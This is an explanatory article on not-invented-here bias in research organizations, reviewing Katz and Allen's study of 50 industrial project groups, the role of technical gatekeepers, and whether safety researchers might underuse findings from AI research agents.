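# Not-invented-here bias in research organizations, and whether safety researchers will underuse findings from AI agents

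## What is not-invented-here bias?

Not-invented-here bias is the habit of believing or using knowledge less than it merits because it came from outside one's own group. The phrase began as slang among engineers in industrial research and development (R&D). Management researchers had adopted it by the time of *Receptivity to innovation* (Clagett, 1967), an MIT master's thesis on how to overcome the bias. Many later authors write "syndrome" instead of "bias" and shorten the name to NIH, which is also the abbreviation for the US National Institutes of Health.

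Suppose a laboratory needs to correct for drift in its instruments. A group at another university has already published a method, with code and tests on several datasets, and the laboratory's members know the paper. They still spend four months building their own correction, which works about as well. This looks like bias because, when a visitor asks why they did not start from the existing code, nobody can name a fault in it. If the members had found an error in the paper, or had failed to get the code running on their instruments, the four months might have been well spent.

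A failed experiment by the VDMA, a German trade association that represents more than 3,100 engineering companies, comes close to a real instance of not-invented-here bias. *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (Hannen, Antons and colleagues, 2019) describes how the association worked with member firms to identify six technical problems they had not solved, posted these to outside solution providers, and received nearly 20 proposals for each. Many were well thought out and feasible, but the firms' developers insisted on in-house solutions. The firms adopted none of the proposals, and the association shelved the initiative. Poor quality is unlikely to explain so many refusals, but the account includes no blind rating of the proposals, so the cause can only be inferred. Hannen and colleagues list other reasons why firms turn outside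 ideas away, including the cost of taking them in, worries about intellectual property, incompatible technology and the risk of unproven ideas. They argue that these do not fully account for what the developers did.

The same question now arises about AI systems, a new kind of outside source. They have begun to propose ideas, run experiments and report results, sometimes in AI safety research, and the people who could use those results may trust them too little or too much.

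### From a belief of groups to an attitude of individuals

Katz and Allen (1980) give the best-known early definition in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, crediting it to folklore among R&D engineers. A group whose membership has been stable for several years may come to believe that it "possesses a monopoly on knowledge in its area of specialization" and see no need to consider that outsiders might produce something important. In this account, the group ignores outside work because it assumes the competition is too far behind to matter, not out of hostility.

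Katz and Allen expected such a belief to grow the longer people worked together, and expected those who held it to talk less with outsiders. So in their study of 50 project groups, they measured how long members had been on the project, whom they talked to and how managers rated the work, but did not ask the engineers what they thought of outsiders.

Antons and Piller (2015), in *Opening the Black Box of "Not Invented Here"*, locate the bias in the individual. In their definition, which Piller (2021) repeats in the lecture slides *Not Invented Here*, a person's negative attitude toward knowledge that has to cross a disciplinary, spatial or functional boundary triggers a bias, which leads the person to use the knowledge less well than they could or to reject it. "Attitude" has its technical sense from social psychology here, a tendency to evaluate an object with favour or disfavour. In this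 case, the person disfavours the knowledge because of the boundary it crossed.

Under the older, group definition, a newly formed team could hardly have the syndrome, because it takes years of stable membership to develop. Under the newer, individual definition, a person can have it on their first day or be the only member of an otherwise open team who has it, and long tenure is one of several possible causes. This definition also lets researchers measure the attitude directly, and Antons, Declerck and colleagues (2017) built explicit and implicit measures of it in *Assessing the not‐invented‐here syndrome*. The obvious remedy also depends on the definition. A manager who accepts the group account will bring in new members, while one who accepts the individual account will try to change how people judge outside ideas.

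However, a definition that leaves out the group can miss effects that depend on who works with whom. When Katz and Allen plotted individual engineers' communication against their time in the job, they saw no clear trend. The decline appeared only after they sorted the engineers by project, so a survey that scores people one at a time could miss it. The two definitions are compatible. A team's shared habits can sustain a member's attitude, and Hannen and colleagues point out that the attitude of a few key decision-makers can close off a whole project or department to outside knowledge.

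### Attitude, judgement and behaviour

Piller's newer definition separates an attitude from the misjudgements and behaviour it causes, while everyday talk about "resistance" treats them all as one thing. The attitude leads a person to underestimate how useful outside knowledge would be and overestimate what it would take to use it. The person then underuses the knowledge or rejects it outright.

Disliking a group, underrating its work and leaving that work unused do not always go together. One member of the laboratory with the drifting instruments may dislike the other group intensely, yet read its paper fairly and run its code the same afternoon. A second bears the group no ill will but underrates its method, assuming from the group's affiliation that the tests must be weak. A third thinks the method is excellent but doesn't use it, because converting ten years of data to the required format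 would take longer than the grant has left to run. Only the second shows not-invented-here bias. A count of dislikes would wrongly include the first researcher, and a count of unused papers would wrongly include the third.

Rejecting an idea that turns out to be right does not prove bias either. Piller's slides list famous scientists who did this: Galileo rejected Kepler's idea that the Moon causes the tides, Huygens and Leibniz rejected Newton's universal gravity, Davy rejected Dalton's atoms, and Lord Kelvin rejected J. J. Thomson's electrons. But Huygens and Leibniz objected that Newton offered no mechanism by which a force could act across empty space, and they could have raised the same objection to a friend's theory. To call their rejection biased, one would have to show that they would have judged the same theory less harshly if it had come from someone closer to them.

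The review *Knowledge rejection* groups the reasons for rejecting knowledge under four conditions: recipients may lack the capacity to use it, lack the motivation, be out of alignment with the source, or doubt that the knowledge is valid. Bias fits most naturally under motivation and alignment, while doubt about validity may be sound.

A group may also fail to use outside knowledge because it lacks the ability to recognize, take in and apply it, which is a separate problem from not-invented-here bias. Organization researchers call this ability absorptive capacity, and it depends on what the group already knows. For example, a laboratory with no statistician may leave a new statistical method unused for years without having a low opinion of it.

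In practice these reasons are hard to separate, because bias can inflate a person's estimate of the work needed to adopt an outside idea. A newsletter of OBHDP, a journal on behaviour and decisions in organizations, describes research on how managers evaluate ideas from outside. Managers worried that an idea would not fit the firm's existing systems, but also that competitors would get ahead. The worry about fit tended to be stronger, and it may well have been justified. But a manager whose attitude toward the source had inflated the estimate would also sincerely believe that the idea "would take too long to integrate". Telling the two cases apart would require an independent estimate of the integration work.

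### What counts as outside

A person belongs to several groups at once, so the same finding can come from inside one of them and outside another. A cancer biologist at a rival institute, for example, is outside the laboratory but works in the same discipline. Antons and Piller therefore classify knowledge transfers by whether they cross each of three boundaries: discipline, organization or function, and place. This gives eight types of transfer. According to *The Not Invented Here Syndrome*, a summary of their article by the software vendor HYPE Innovation, only one of the eight is wholly internal, as when two members of the same team, with the same location and training, exchange a memo about their own subject. By this classification, much of the knowledge that colleagues in a large laboratory share already crosses at least one boundary.

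An outsider can be another team in the same building or another firm. According to Hannen and colleagues, Hussinger and Wastyn's *In Search for the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome* found that knowledge from competitors was more likely to meet internal resistance than knowledge from other external sources. Geography can also divide people who share an employer. In *Beating 'Not Invented Here' Syndrome*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, a former managing director of the German subsidiary of SC Johnson, the American household-goods company, recalls an air freshener that an Asian subsidiary had launched successfully. The larger company paid it little attention, but the German subsidiary came across it by chance and launched it as Brise One Touch. He attributes the neglect "in part", and only "apparently", to a preference for innovations from the United States. This is one manager's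 recollection, but it is useful because the product came from neither a rival nor a foreign discipline.

Another kind of boundary does not fit clearly into any of the three. Readers may discount a finding because of the kind of author it has, such as an amateur, a student, a company's marketing department or a machine. They may not see such an author as someone whose results they should build on, even if the author works in their own field and building.

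### Deserved and undeserved discounts

A source discount is how much less people believe or use a finding because of who or what produced it. Some discounting is often correct because sources differ in reliability. The part of the discount that matches a real difference in reliability is the warranted discount, and the rest is the excess discount. Not-invented-here bias is an excess discount applied to a source because it is outside the group.

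For belief, the arithmetic is a subtraction. Let *b* be the confidence that a group places in a result, and *r* the share of results from that source that hold up when somebody checks them. Then:

- source discount = *b*(inside) − *b*(outside)
- warranted discount = *r*(inside) − *r*(outside)
- excess discount = source discount − warranted discount

In an invented example, the laboratory gives a result 80% confidence if one of its members produced it and 50% if the other university did, so the source discount is 30 percentage points. If 80% of in-house results and 70% of the other group's hold up, 10 of those points are warranted and 20 are excess. If instead only 60% of in-house results hold up, and the other group's rate stays at 70%, the outsiders are more reliable, the warranted discount is minus 10 points, and the excess rises to 40. Half of that excess comes from the laboratory overrating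 its own results, and it could remove that half without changing its opinion of anyone else. The excess can also fall below zero, which means the group trusts outsiders more than it should.

Measuring discounts in use requires another term, because a reliable result may still be hard to adopt. Researchers seldom know *r* in advance, especially for a new kind of source, so they need deliberate tests to distinguish deserved doubt from bias.

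### AI research agents as a borderline case

An AI research agent is an AI system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and reports results with little human direction. A safety researcher studies how to make AI systems behave as intended and how to check that they do. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, already runs agents on AI safety problems and calls them automated alignment researchers.

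Scientists may be justified in discounting agents' work somewhat. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas with five agent frameworks and five language models. The ideas were more concentrated than human-authored papers in the same research area, and they stayed much closer to the starting literature than later human work did. These results give scientists a reason to expect little novelty from agents, but they concern the choice of ideas and are no reason to doubt that an agent ran an experiment properly or reported the outcome correctly.

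It is not obvious whether an AI agent is an outsider. It may run on the team's own computers, work in its code, read its notes and stick to its subject. By discipline, organization and location, the agent's report could count as internal, like a memo between two teammates. Ownership of ideas can also be unclear. For *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (2026), researchers asked scientists to judge AI-generated ideas derived from the scientists' own papers, and it is hard to say whether such an idea is the scientist's own or an outsider's.

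People may still treat the agent as an outsider. *Competent but Rigid* (2023), an interview study of AI in group decision-making, reports that several participants did not want an AI as an equal member of the group even if the technology became very good. The paper suggests stereotypes and favouritism toward one's own group as possible reasons, but does not test them. The reluctance may not be bias, since a person can deny a machine an equal vote for reasons such as accountability and still give its findings full weight.

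An AI can influence people even when they see it as an outsider. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024) ran two randomized experiments, one of which gave teams of three or four people a puzzle to solve with a voice assistant. The AI influenced how people later talked to one another, even when they reported little trust in it. But people who pick up an assistant's vocabulary may still not rely on its results.

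A team might also discount an agent's finding because a machine produced it, whether or not the team sees the agent as an outsider. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people rely on an algorithm less than on a person who does no better. The opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, is to give the same advice more weight when it is said to come from an algorithm. Getting the team to see the agent as a member might help a lot if they discount its findings because it is an outsider, but may do little if the cause is algorithm aversion.

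Some evidence suggests that belonging to the same group can matter more to people than whether the other member is a human or a machine. *Potential Ways to Detect Unfairness in HRI* (2023), a paper on human-robot interaction, cites experiments in which people favoured a robot from their own group, and one in which they assigned "painful" noise blasts to humans from another group to spare robots from their own. The groups and settings were artificial, and sparing a robot is different from believing it. Still, people do not necessarily treat machines as outsiders, and colleagues in the same laboratory may differ on this. A safety researcher who chose an agent's question, wrote its instructions and repaired its code may think of the result as her own, while a colleague regards it as machine output.

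## What did the study of 50 industrial project groups find?

The classic evidence that stable research groups lose touch with outsiders comes from one R&D facility of a large American corporation. Katz and Allen found that managers gave lower ratings to groups whose members had spent, on average, five years or more on their project. These groups also talked less often with professionals outside the company. Their members talked less with one another too. Katz and Allen had not expected this, and a low opinion of outsiders does not easily explain it.

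### How they measured tenure, talk and performance

The facility stood apart from the rest of the corporation and had about 735 employees. Its 345 engineers and scientists worked in 61 project groups of 3 to 15 people, on long-running problems such as fibre forming and urethane development. Each person belonged to only one group. Katz and Allen obtained complete data on 50 of the groups.

The study measured each group's mean tenure, the average time its members had spent on the project. Mean tenure can be short even when the project is old. *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Communication and Project Performance* (Katz, 1980), a companion paper on the same 50 groups, gives the example of an electronics company that had worked on a flat television tube for over 25 years but whose current team had a mean tenure of 2.3 years. Among the groups at the facility, mean tenure ranged from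 several months to almost 13 years and averaged 3.41 years.

On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the professionals marked on a prepared list whom they had talked to about work and how often. The response rate was 93%, and both parties reported 68% of the conversations inside the laboratory. Katz and Allen sorted the conversations by whom they were with: members of the same project, the rest of the department, other departments of the laboratory, other corporate divisions such as marketing and manufacturing, outside professionals such as university researchers and consultants, and suppliers and customers. They left out social talk and written communication. Katz defends this by arguing that engineers pick up most new ideas by talking, but it means that a group that read widely and talked to no outsiders would look isolated.

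Seven department managers and two laboratory directors used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew well enough to judge. Each project had 4.7 raters on average, and they largely agreed (the reliability of the averaged scores was .81). The managers did not know the purpose of the ratings, and according to Katz none of them could easily pick out the long-tenured groups afterwards. Prejudice against long-tenured groups is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

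### Performance by tenure

Katz and Allen divided the 50 groups into five bands of ten.

| Mean tenure (years) | Mean performance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1.4 | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5–2.4 | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5–3.4 | 4.87 | 0.70 |
| 3.5–4.9 | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 or more | 4.07 | 0.52 |

Performance is lower in the newest groups, nearly flat from 1.5 to 5 years, and about 0.8 points lower after that. Managers rated all ten of the oldest groups average or below average. Differences this large between the bands would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and they account for about a fifth of the variation in the ratings, calculated from the reported test statistic. The evidence is probably a little weaker than this, because Katz explains in the companion paper that the cut-offs at 1.5 and 5 years came from the shape of the plotted data. Choosing categories after looking at the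 data tends to exaggerate differences between them, although these cut-offs also match earlier studies.

Long-tenured groups have older members, so the decline might have come from engineers' outdated skills. To check this, Katz and Allen computed partial correlations, which show how two quantities vary together when a third is held constant, for the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years. Tenure and performance correlated at −.39. This weakened to −.28 with the members' mean age held constant, and to −.33 with their time at the organization held constant. Age correlated with performance at −.28, but at only −.08 with tenure held constant.

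Time on the project predicted performance better than age did. But with only 30 groups, the −.28 that remains for tenure is significant at the 10% level only on a one-sided test. Tenure and mean age correlated at .47 across all 50 groups, and a sample this small cannot reliably separate their effects.

### The fitted curve

Katz and Allen also summarized the relation in a formula, where *Y* is performance and *X* is mean tenure in years:

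*Y* = 4.89 × *X*^0.27 × *e*^(−0.10*X*)

The factor *X*^0.27 rises quickly at first and then more slowly. Katz and Allen interpret this rise as team building, as members learn the technology and one another's abilities. The other factor, *e*^(−0.10*X*), falls by about 10% a year. They suggest this decline "perhaps" reflects not-invented-here bias, but write that its causes are still undetermined.

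The product peaks at 0.27 / 0.10 = 2.7 years, where the two effects balance. It is about 4.4 at one year, 4.9 at the peak, 4.6 at five years and 3.9 at eight.

Katz and Allen report that the formula accounts for over 80% of the variance, but they fitted it to smoothed data, replacing individual ratings with averages over ten groups of similar tenure. Averaging removes most of the scatter between groups. Neighbouring points also share nine of their ten groups, so they fall close to a smooth line almost whatever the underlying relation is. The 80% therefore describes how well the formula fits the averages, not how well it would predict an individual group's rating.

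The companion paper allows a rough comparison. In it, Katz fitted a different curve, a quadratic, to the original ratings and obtained a multiple correlation of .29, which corresponds to about 8% of the variance. He smoothed the ratings only to visualize them, and tested the pattern on the unsmoothed scores.

The formula also gives odd results. At 12 years it yields 2.9, lower than any of the 50 groups scored. Without decay, the team-building factor multiplied by 4.89 passes the top of the seven-point scale before the fourth year. This matters because Katz and Allen treat the team-building curve as the performance that better management might approach. Their data support a plateau followed by lower ratings but can't show how much a group would gain if its members stayed in touch with outsiders.

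The companion paper did not confirm another of their results. Katz and Allen had found that groups did best when the standard deviation of their members' tenure was about three years, and took this as support for gradual turnover. But groups with a high average tenure tend to have a wide spread (the two correlated at .51). When Katz divided the spread by the average to remove this overlap, he found no clear relation with performance. The case for rotating staff therefore depends only on average tenure.

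### Who talked less, and with whom

Among the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years, conversations with outside professionals fell as tenure rose (a correlation of about −.32), and so did conversations within the team (about −.39). Katz and Allen had predicted the first decline but expected members of long-standing teams to talk more with one another. Contact with suppliers and customers hardly changed with tenure (.03), and Katz and Allen found no strong decline in contact with the rest of the laboratory.

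They suggest that members of an old team have specialized in separate parts of the project and have less to discuss, and that the work has become routine. *Project Performance and the Influence of Group Longevity* (Katz, 1982) develops the second idea. In Katz's account, people in a new job first learn how the place works, then start to innovate, and eventually settle into satisfying habits and become less interested in the job's challenges. This would explain why they talk less to each other as well as to outsiders. It is a different problem from undervaluing outside work, since a bored engineer may judge a rival's method accurately and still not want to start anything new.

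Katz and Allen then tested whether the loss of communication accounted for the lower ratings. They separated the groups by type of work because each type depends on different contacts. Research groups seek new knowledge, development groups build new products and processes, and technical service groups improve existing ones. The table shows the correlation between tenure and performance before and after holding one kind of communication constant.

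| Type of work (groups) | Tenure and performance | Holding talk within the team constant | Holding talk with other divisions constant | Holding talk with outside professionals constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research (6) | −.62 | too few groups | too few groups | too few groups |
| Development (12) | −.39 | −.46 | −.20 | −.42 |
| Technical service (12) | −.44 | −.20 | −.45 | −.36 |

Controlling for contact with divisions such as marketing and manufacturing halves the association with tenure in development groups, and controlling for communication within the team halves it in technical service groups. Controlling for contact with outside professionals, the kind of contact most relevant to not-invented-here bias, changes the association little in either type of group.

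Katz and Allen point out that development groups usually get outside knowledge through a gatekeeper, a colleague with many contacts inside and outside the lab, so the other members' contacts matter less. Katz adds that marketing and manufacturing often compete with R&D, and that a team might dismiss them as it would a rival laboratory. That is possible, but losing touch with the people who will make and sell a product could harm a project even if the team isn't biased against them.

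Harm from lost outside contact should be easiest to find in research groups. In the companion paper, Katz examined all 12 of them and found that contact with outside professionals was the kind of communication that predicted their ratings. Among the six with longer tenure, this contact fell as tenure rose (correlation of −.51). These results are in the direction that not-invented-here bias would predict, but six groups are too few to test whether the lost contact explains the lower performance.

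Katz also ran regressions on all the groups of each type and found that tenure did not significantly improve the prediction of performance once he had accounted for communication. He concludes that tenure may affect performance partly through communication. However, adding tenure raised the explained variance from about 22% to 34% in the 21 development groups, and from about 14% to 31% in the 17 technical service groups. These increases would be large if real, but with so few groups they could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Tenure could therefore still affect performance in other ways.

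The abstract of the journal version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), attributes the decline to less communication among group members and between them and critical outside sources. This is a fair summary of which measures fell together, and it is a broader claim than saying that groups did worse because they ignored outside technology.

### Other explanations for the pattern

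Katz and Allen did not measure attitudes, so a fall in conversation could reflect a low opinion of outsiders or a project that no longer needed them. They also never assessed the quality of the outside work, so the study cannot separate a warranted discount from an excessive one. In the companion paper, Katz makes his argument about low opinions of outsiders "regardless of whether such an attitude is warranted". He also reports that the long-tenured groups did not differ significantly from those of medium tenure in the number of professional journals their members read. The engineers reported their own reading, perhaps inaccurately, but the result fits poorly with the idea that the long-tenured groups had dismissed outside work.

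The study is also cross-sectional, meaning that it compares different groups at about the same time and does not follow any group as it ages. If managers send new recruits to promising projects and leave disappointing ones alone, the disappointing projects would end up with the longest-serving teams even if long service did no damage. Poor results could also drive away outside contacts, who may have little reason to keep calling a team that is stuck. Katz acknowledges that influence probably runs in both directions, and that without long-term data one can only speculate about decline. Yet in the abstract of the companion article, as published in *Administrative Science Quarterly*, Katz writes that the reductions in communication were "shown to affect adversely" the groups' performance, which a cross-sectional study cannot show.

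There is some evidence against the simplest rival explanation, that the weaker engineers had collected in the long-tenured groups. Within five years of the original study, the company had promoted 13% of engineers from the long-tenured groups to higher management, against 15% from the medium-tenured groups. On a separate ladder for technical achievement, the long-tenured groups did slightly better, at 19% against 12%. The company may still have promoted good engineers out of projects that were going badly. Members of groups of different tenure also gave similar answers when asked how fast the techniques and skills they needed were changing, which makes it less likely that the long-tenured groups had simply been working in fields that changed more slowly.

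Another problem is that the managers' ratings took into account how well each group cooperated with other parts of the organization, as well as its schedules, budgets and innovativeness. A group that seldom spoke to marketing could therefore get a lower rating, whatever the quality of its technical work. Some of the link between communication and performance may exist because the ratings partly measured communication too.

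### Earlier and later evidence

Katz and Allen cite three earlier studies that also found performance rising and then falling with tenure. Shepard (1956) found a peak at an average tenure of about 16 months, Pelz and Andrews (1966) at about four or five years, and Smith (1970) at three to four years among 49 groups in an oil company's laboratory. These peaks are years apart, which is a reason not to treat 2.7 years, or the five-year mark, as a general limit. Katz and Allen suspected that the earlier samples mixed project teams with departments organized around a specialty, whose varied work might keep members up to date for longer.

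Katz himself produced the most direct challenge to the result in *The Influence of Group Longevity on Project Member Responses* (1983), which covered 71 project groups in ten corporations. Twenty-five of the groups had an average tenure of at least five years. Many of these performed just as well as newer groups, and the range of performance scores was very similar at every level of tenure. At the original facility, by contrast, none of the ten oldest groups had performed especially well.

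The two results are not strictly comparable, because in the later study managers rated each team against what they expected of it, and a team that had declined years earlier could meet a lowered expectation. Still, the comparison shows that long-tenured teams are not always rated poorly. Members of the better-performing long-tenured groups tended to rate their managers more highly on nearly all the functions Katz measured, including technical competence and keeping up with the profession. Newer groups tended to perform better the more challenging their members found the work, but this correlation weakened or even reversed after five years. That fits Katz's account of fading interest in the job at least as well as it fits not-invented-here bias.

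*Team tenure and team performance* (Gonzalez-Mulé, Cockburn and colleagues, 2020) drew on a much larger body of evidence, 622 effect sizes from 169 studies, and found that teams with more tenure performed better on average. This held for members' individual tenures added together, for the time they had spent together as a team, and for the spread of tenure within the team. The result is evidence against a general rule that teams get worse as they age. The oldest teams could still decline, because the overall association can be positive if most teams are still in the years when working together helps. The analysis was also not limited to R&D groups, which may suffer more than most teams from losing touch with their field.

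Research on scientific teams supports both sides. The preprint *Freshness, Persistence and Success* (2025) reviews evidence that repeated collaboration improves a team's chances of success, especially when its members differ in discipline, scientific age or impact. It also reviews evidence that teams with fewer previous collaborations produce more original work. In *Team formation and team impact* (2022), Liu, Jaiswal and colleagues measured success by citations and started from the position that the best share of new members was unclear.

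Both findings can be true if familiarity helps people finish a paper while newcomers bring ideas the others would not have had. But co-authors may work together for a few months and then not meet again for years, which is a different kind of familiarity from staying in the same project group throughout. A count of past co-authorships also does not measure whether anyone on the team had stopped listening to outsiders.

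## How does outside knowledge get into a research lab?

A project group whose members seldom talk to outsiders may still keep up with outside work, because one or two of them follow it and tell the rest. Thomas Allen, co-author of the 50-group study, found this pattern in more than a decade of research at large American companies, collected in *Managing the Flow of Technology* (1977). Most engineers learned of new outside technology from a few colleagues who read widely and knew people elsewhere. Allen called these colleagues gatekeepers. If a group relies on one gatekeeper, that person's departure or prejudice can cut the others off from outside work.

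### How researchers identify gatekeepers

Lecture slides on Allen's work from MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) compare the people who communicated most inside each laboratory with the rest of its staff. The high communicators read significantly more refereed journals in nine of ten laboratories and had more regular informal contacts outside the organization in all seven laboratories compared. According to the slides, gatekeepers were among the best technical performers, usually worked at the first level of supervision or below, and were easy to identify because everyone knew who they were.

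Researchers identify gatekeepers from communication data by counting each person's contacts inside and outside the organization and selecting those in the top fifth on both counts. This cut-off is relative, so someone will be in the top fifth for outside contact even in a laboratory where nobody has much.

Allen found that almost 20% of staff were on both lists, according to Whelan, Teigland and colleagues in *How Internet technologies impact information flows in R&D; reconsidering the technological gatekeeper*. The overlap would be about 4% (a fifth of a fifth) if inside and outside contact were unrelated, and 20% if the same people led on both.

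Outside contacts are of little use to a group if the person who has them rarely talks to colleagues. The MIT slides give the example of engineers visiting from abroad, who had many foreign contacts but too few domestic ones to act as gatekeepers for foreign technology. Those who did act as gatekeepers had usually worked abroad and returned home.

A gatekeeper is one kind of boundary spanner, a person whose contacts link a group to other groups. Katz and Tushman (1982), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Effects of Boundary Spanning and Project Supervision*, also identified internal liaisons, who link a project to other parts of the same company. A liaison may know what marketing wants without knowing about a rival's new process. Eight of the project supervisors they studied were only gatekeepers, 11 were only liaisons, and seven were both.

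### Two steps and a local vocabulary

Outside knowledge reaches a team through a gatekeeper in two steps. The gatekeeper first reads or hears about something and works out what it means, then explains it to colleagues in terms that fit their own work. Taylor (1977), in *A longitudinal analysis of technical communication in research and development*, found the same two-step flow in five years of data on 184 engineers in one laboratory.

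The second step is necessary because engineers often do not understand one another, even when they work in the same field. Katz and Tushman (1979) explain why in *External Communication and Project Performance*. People who work together develop a shorthand for their problems, shaped by their company's equipment, priorities and past decisions. This shorthand lets them say a lot to each other in a few words, but it makes conversations with outsiders slower and more prone to error. Katz and Tushman call this difficulty communication impedance.

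Suppose a supplier's chemist tells an engineer that a polymer is "stable", meaning it does not break down when heated. People in the engineer's laboratory call a fibre "stable" when its thickness is even along the spool. The engineer orders the polymer, gets uneven fibre and concludes that the supplier is unreliable. A gatekeeper who knew both meanings would have asked which one the chemist meant.

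Engineers pick up much of this local vocabulary on the job. In *Communication Patterns, Project Performance and Task Characteristics*, their other 1979 paper, Katz and Tushman point out that an engineering education does not teach people to be engineers at DuPont or Westinghouse, and that new recruits need substantial time to learn this.

### Which projects did better with a gatekeeper?

Several earlier studies had found that groups or individuals with more contact outside their organization performed worse. But Hagstrom (1965) had found that university scientists who had more contact with colleagues at other universities were more productive. Local vocabularies could explain both results. A scientist studying the physics of glass shares problems, methods and terms with glass physicists everywhere and can talk to them directly, while an engineer developing a product has to fit outside ideas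 to one company's requirements.

Katz and Tushman therefore predicted that development and technical service projects would do better with a gatekeeper and that research projects would do better without one. They tested this with data from the same facility as the 50-group study, using the same 15 weeks of recorded conversations and the same managers' ratings, so their results are not independent evidence from a second laboratory.

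Twenty projects had a gatekeeper and 40 did not. The two groups' average ratings were almost the same, at 4.70 and 4.53 on the seven-point scale, but the results differed between types of work. The last two columns of the table show how a project's total outside contact correlated with its rating.

| Type of work | Projects with / without a gatekeeper | Correlation of a gatekeeper's presence with performance | Outside contact and performance, with a gatekeeper | Outside contact and performance, without one |
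|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 / 9 | −.47 | .53 | .46 |
| Development | 8 / 15 | .51 | .31 | −.45 |
| Technical service | 7 / 16 | no significant difference | .31 | −.19 |

Development projects with a gatekeeper received higher ratings, as predicted. Those without one tended to do worse the more their members talked to outsiders. A supervisor could not simply take the gatekeeper's place. In development projects whose supervisor was not a gatekeeper, the supervisor's outside contact correlated negatively with performance (−.51).

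Gatekeepers may also help their colleagues talk to outsiders themselves. When Katz and Tushman left out the gatekeeper's conversations, the other members' outside contact correlated with performance at .55 in development projects and .64 in technical service projects. They suggest gatekeepers coach colleagues, for instance by directing them to useful people and helping them interpret what they hear. If so, a gatekeeper can make a group less dependent on one person for outside knowledge.

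Research projects with a gatekeeper received lower ratings than those without, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the development result. A calculation from the reported figures shows that a correlation of −.47 across 14 projects reaches the 5% level only on a one-sided test, while the development result passes a two-sided test. The negative correlation also doesn't show that a gatekeeper harms a research project, because the projects with gatekeepers may have been those where most members had stopped following outside work themselves.

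The other 1979 paper looks at this more directly, by measuring how evenly a project's members shared its outside contacts. Katz and Tushman could classify 55 of the 61 projects for this analysis. Research projects did better when many members talked to outside professionals, while technical service projects did better when a few members handled most of those conversations. Development projects tended to do better when a few people dealt with outside consultants, though this pattern was weaker. But they did better when contact with marketing, manufacturing and other divisions of their own company was shared widely among members.

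Some of the figures in that paper are suspiciously high. Four measures of communication together correlated at about .95 with the ratings of research projects. But Katz and Tushman had chosen those four step by step from a longer list, and there were only 13 research projects, so the correlation could partly reflect chance.

As in the 50-group study, the direction of influence is uncertain. A development group in trouble may call in more consultants, which would produce a negative correlation without any failure of translation, and well-connected engineers may get themselves assigned to promising projects. Projects with and without gatekeepers did not differ significantly in their members' age, education or tenure, which rules out some simpler explanations.

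Technical service projects did not fit the prediction, since they also do local work but performed no better with a gatekeeper. Katz and Tushman suggest that these projects use mature technology, which senior managers can follow and explain through ordinary channels. They offered this explanation after seeing the result and did not test it separately. The abstract of the version published in *Management Science* (Tushman and Katz, 1980) describes gatekeepers as a link for "locally oriented" projects in general, but the performance evidence supports this only for development projects.

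### Why did long-serving groups lack gatekeepers?

If development groups depend on gatekeepers, the low ratings of the longest-serving groups may be related to not having one. Katz and Allen report that none of the five development groups with an average tenure of at least five years had a gatekeeper, but say their data did not allow them to study this further.

This observation suggests a connection between long tenure and missing gatekeepers, but with only five groups it is far from establishing one. If eight of 23 development projects had a gatekeeper and those eight were distributed at random, any given five projects would all lack one about 9% of the time.

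If the connection is real, the group's attitude may not be the cause. In *An Investigation Into the Managerial Roles and Career Paths of Gatekeepers*, Katz and Tushman (1981) traced the facility's supervisors five years after the original study. Of the 15 who had been gatekeepers, three had left the company and 11 of the other 12 had become higher-level managers. Only 37% of the supervisors who were not gatekeepers had moved into management.

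A long-running group could therefore lose its link to outside technology because the company promoted the gatekeeper who provided it, even if the remaining members have no prejudice against outsiders. Groups with a low opinion of outsiders might also stop producing gatekeepers, since members have little reason to keep bringing in news that nobody wants. A group that lost its gatekeeper to promotion needs a replacement, but a prejudiced group might ignore the replacement too.

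### Gatekeepers and the internet

Allen did his research when finding outside information took time and often required knowing the right people. Whelan and colleagues thought the internet might have made gatekeepers unnecessary. In early 2008 they studied the Irish R&D group of an American medical-device company, where all 76 professionals had internet access at their desks. They surveyed the group about its use of outside sources and its technical discussions, then interviewed 11 members.

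Whelan and colleagues classified 70 people and found only four gatekeepers (about 6%), who were in the top fifth both for using outside information and for talking with colleagues. Ten others were in the top fifth only for using outside information, and another ten only for talking with colleagues. About three people would have been in both groups by chance, so the strong overlap that Allen found had nearly disappeared.

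The interviews suggest that people in this group had divided the gatekeeper's work between them. Some scanned websites, journals and conferences for new developments, and others spread the results. One scanner said that finding anything useful took a lot of time, so she passed most of the discoveries she could not use herself to a well-connected colleague who knew what everyone was working on. Both scanners interviewed had recently completed PhDs and had deep knowledge of a narrow field. The people who spread information tended to know a little about many parts of the group's work.

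The spreaders usually sent a short email explaining why a finding might matter to the recipient. Many colleagues saw only the first two or three lines before deciding whether to delete it, so a good finding could go unread because of a poor introduction. Interested colleagues then came to discuss the finding in person. Several interviewees said that email could alert people to a new technology, but they needed to talk face to face to work out how to use it.

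Harada (2003), whom Whelan and colleagues cite, had already found a similar separation at a Japanese R&D firm, where the people with the most outside contact were largely different from those with the most contact inside the firm. Harada inferred that information passed from one group to the other, although communication counts alone could not show this. In the Irish interviews, people described the handover themselves.

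Whelan and colleagues attribute the division of labour to the amount of information now available, which is plausible because scanners complained about having too much to read. But the study covers one group at one time, and its measure of outside contact included internet use, which Allen's could not. The group might have divided its work this way before it had the internet.

AI systems that search and summarize papers could take over some of the scanning. But in the Irish group, someone also had to recognize what was really new and know which colleague could use it. An AI system with access to project plans might help match findings to colleagues, but its users would have to decide how much to trust its selections.

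### When gatekeepers fail

Colleagues rarely find out what a gatekeeper has left out. The studies by Katz and Tushman counted conversations, not individual findings, so they cannot show how often gatekeepers discarded something valuable. A gatekeeper who underrates a rival laboratory could keep its work from a whole team, and the team would look uninterested even if its members would have judged the work fairly.

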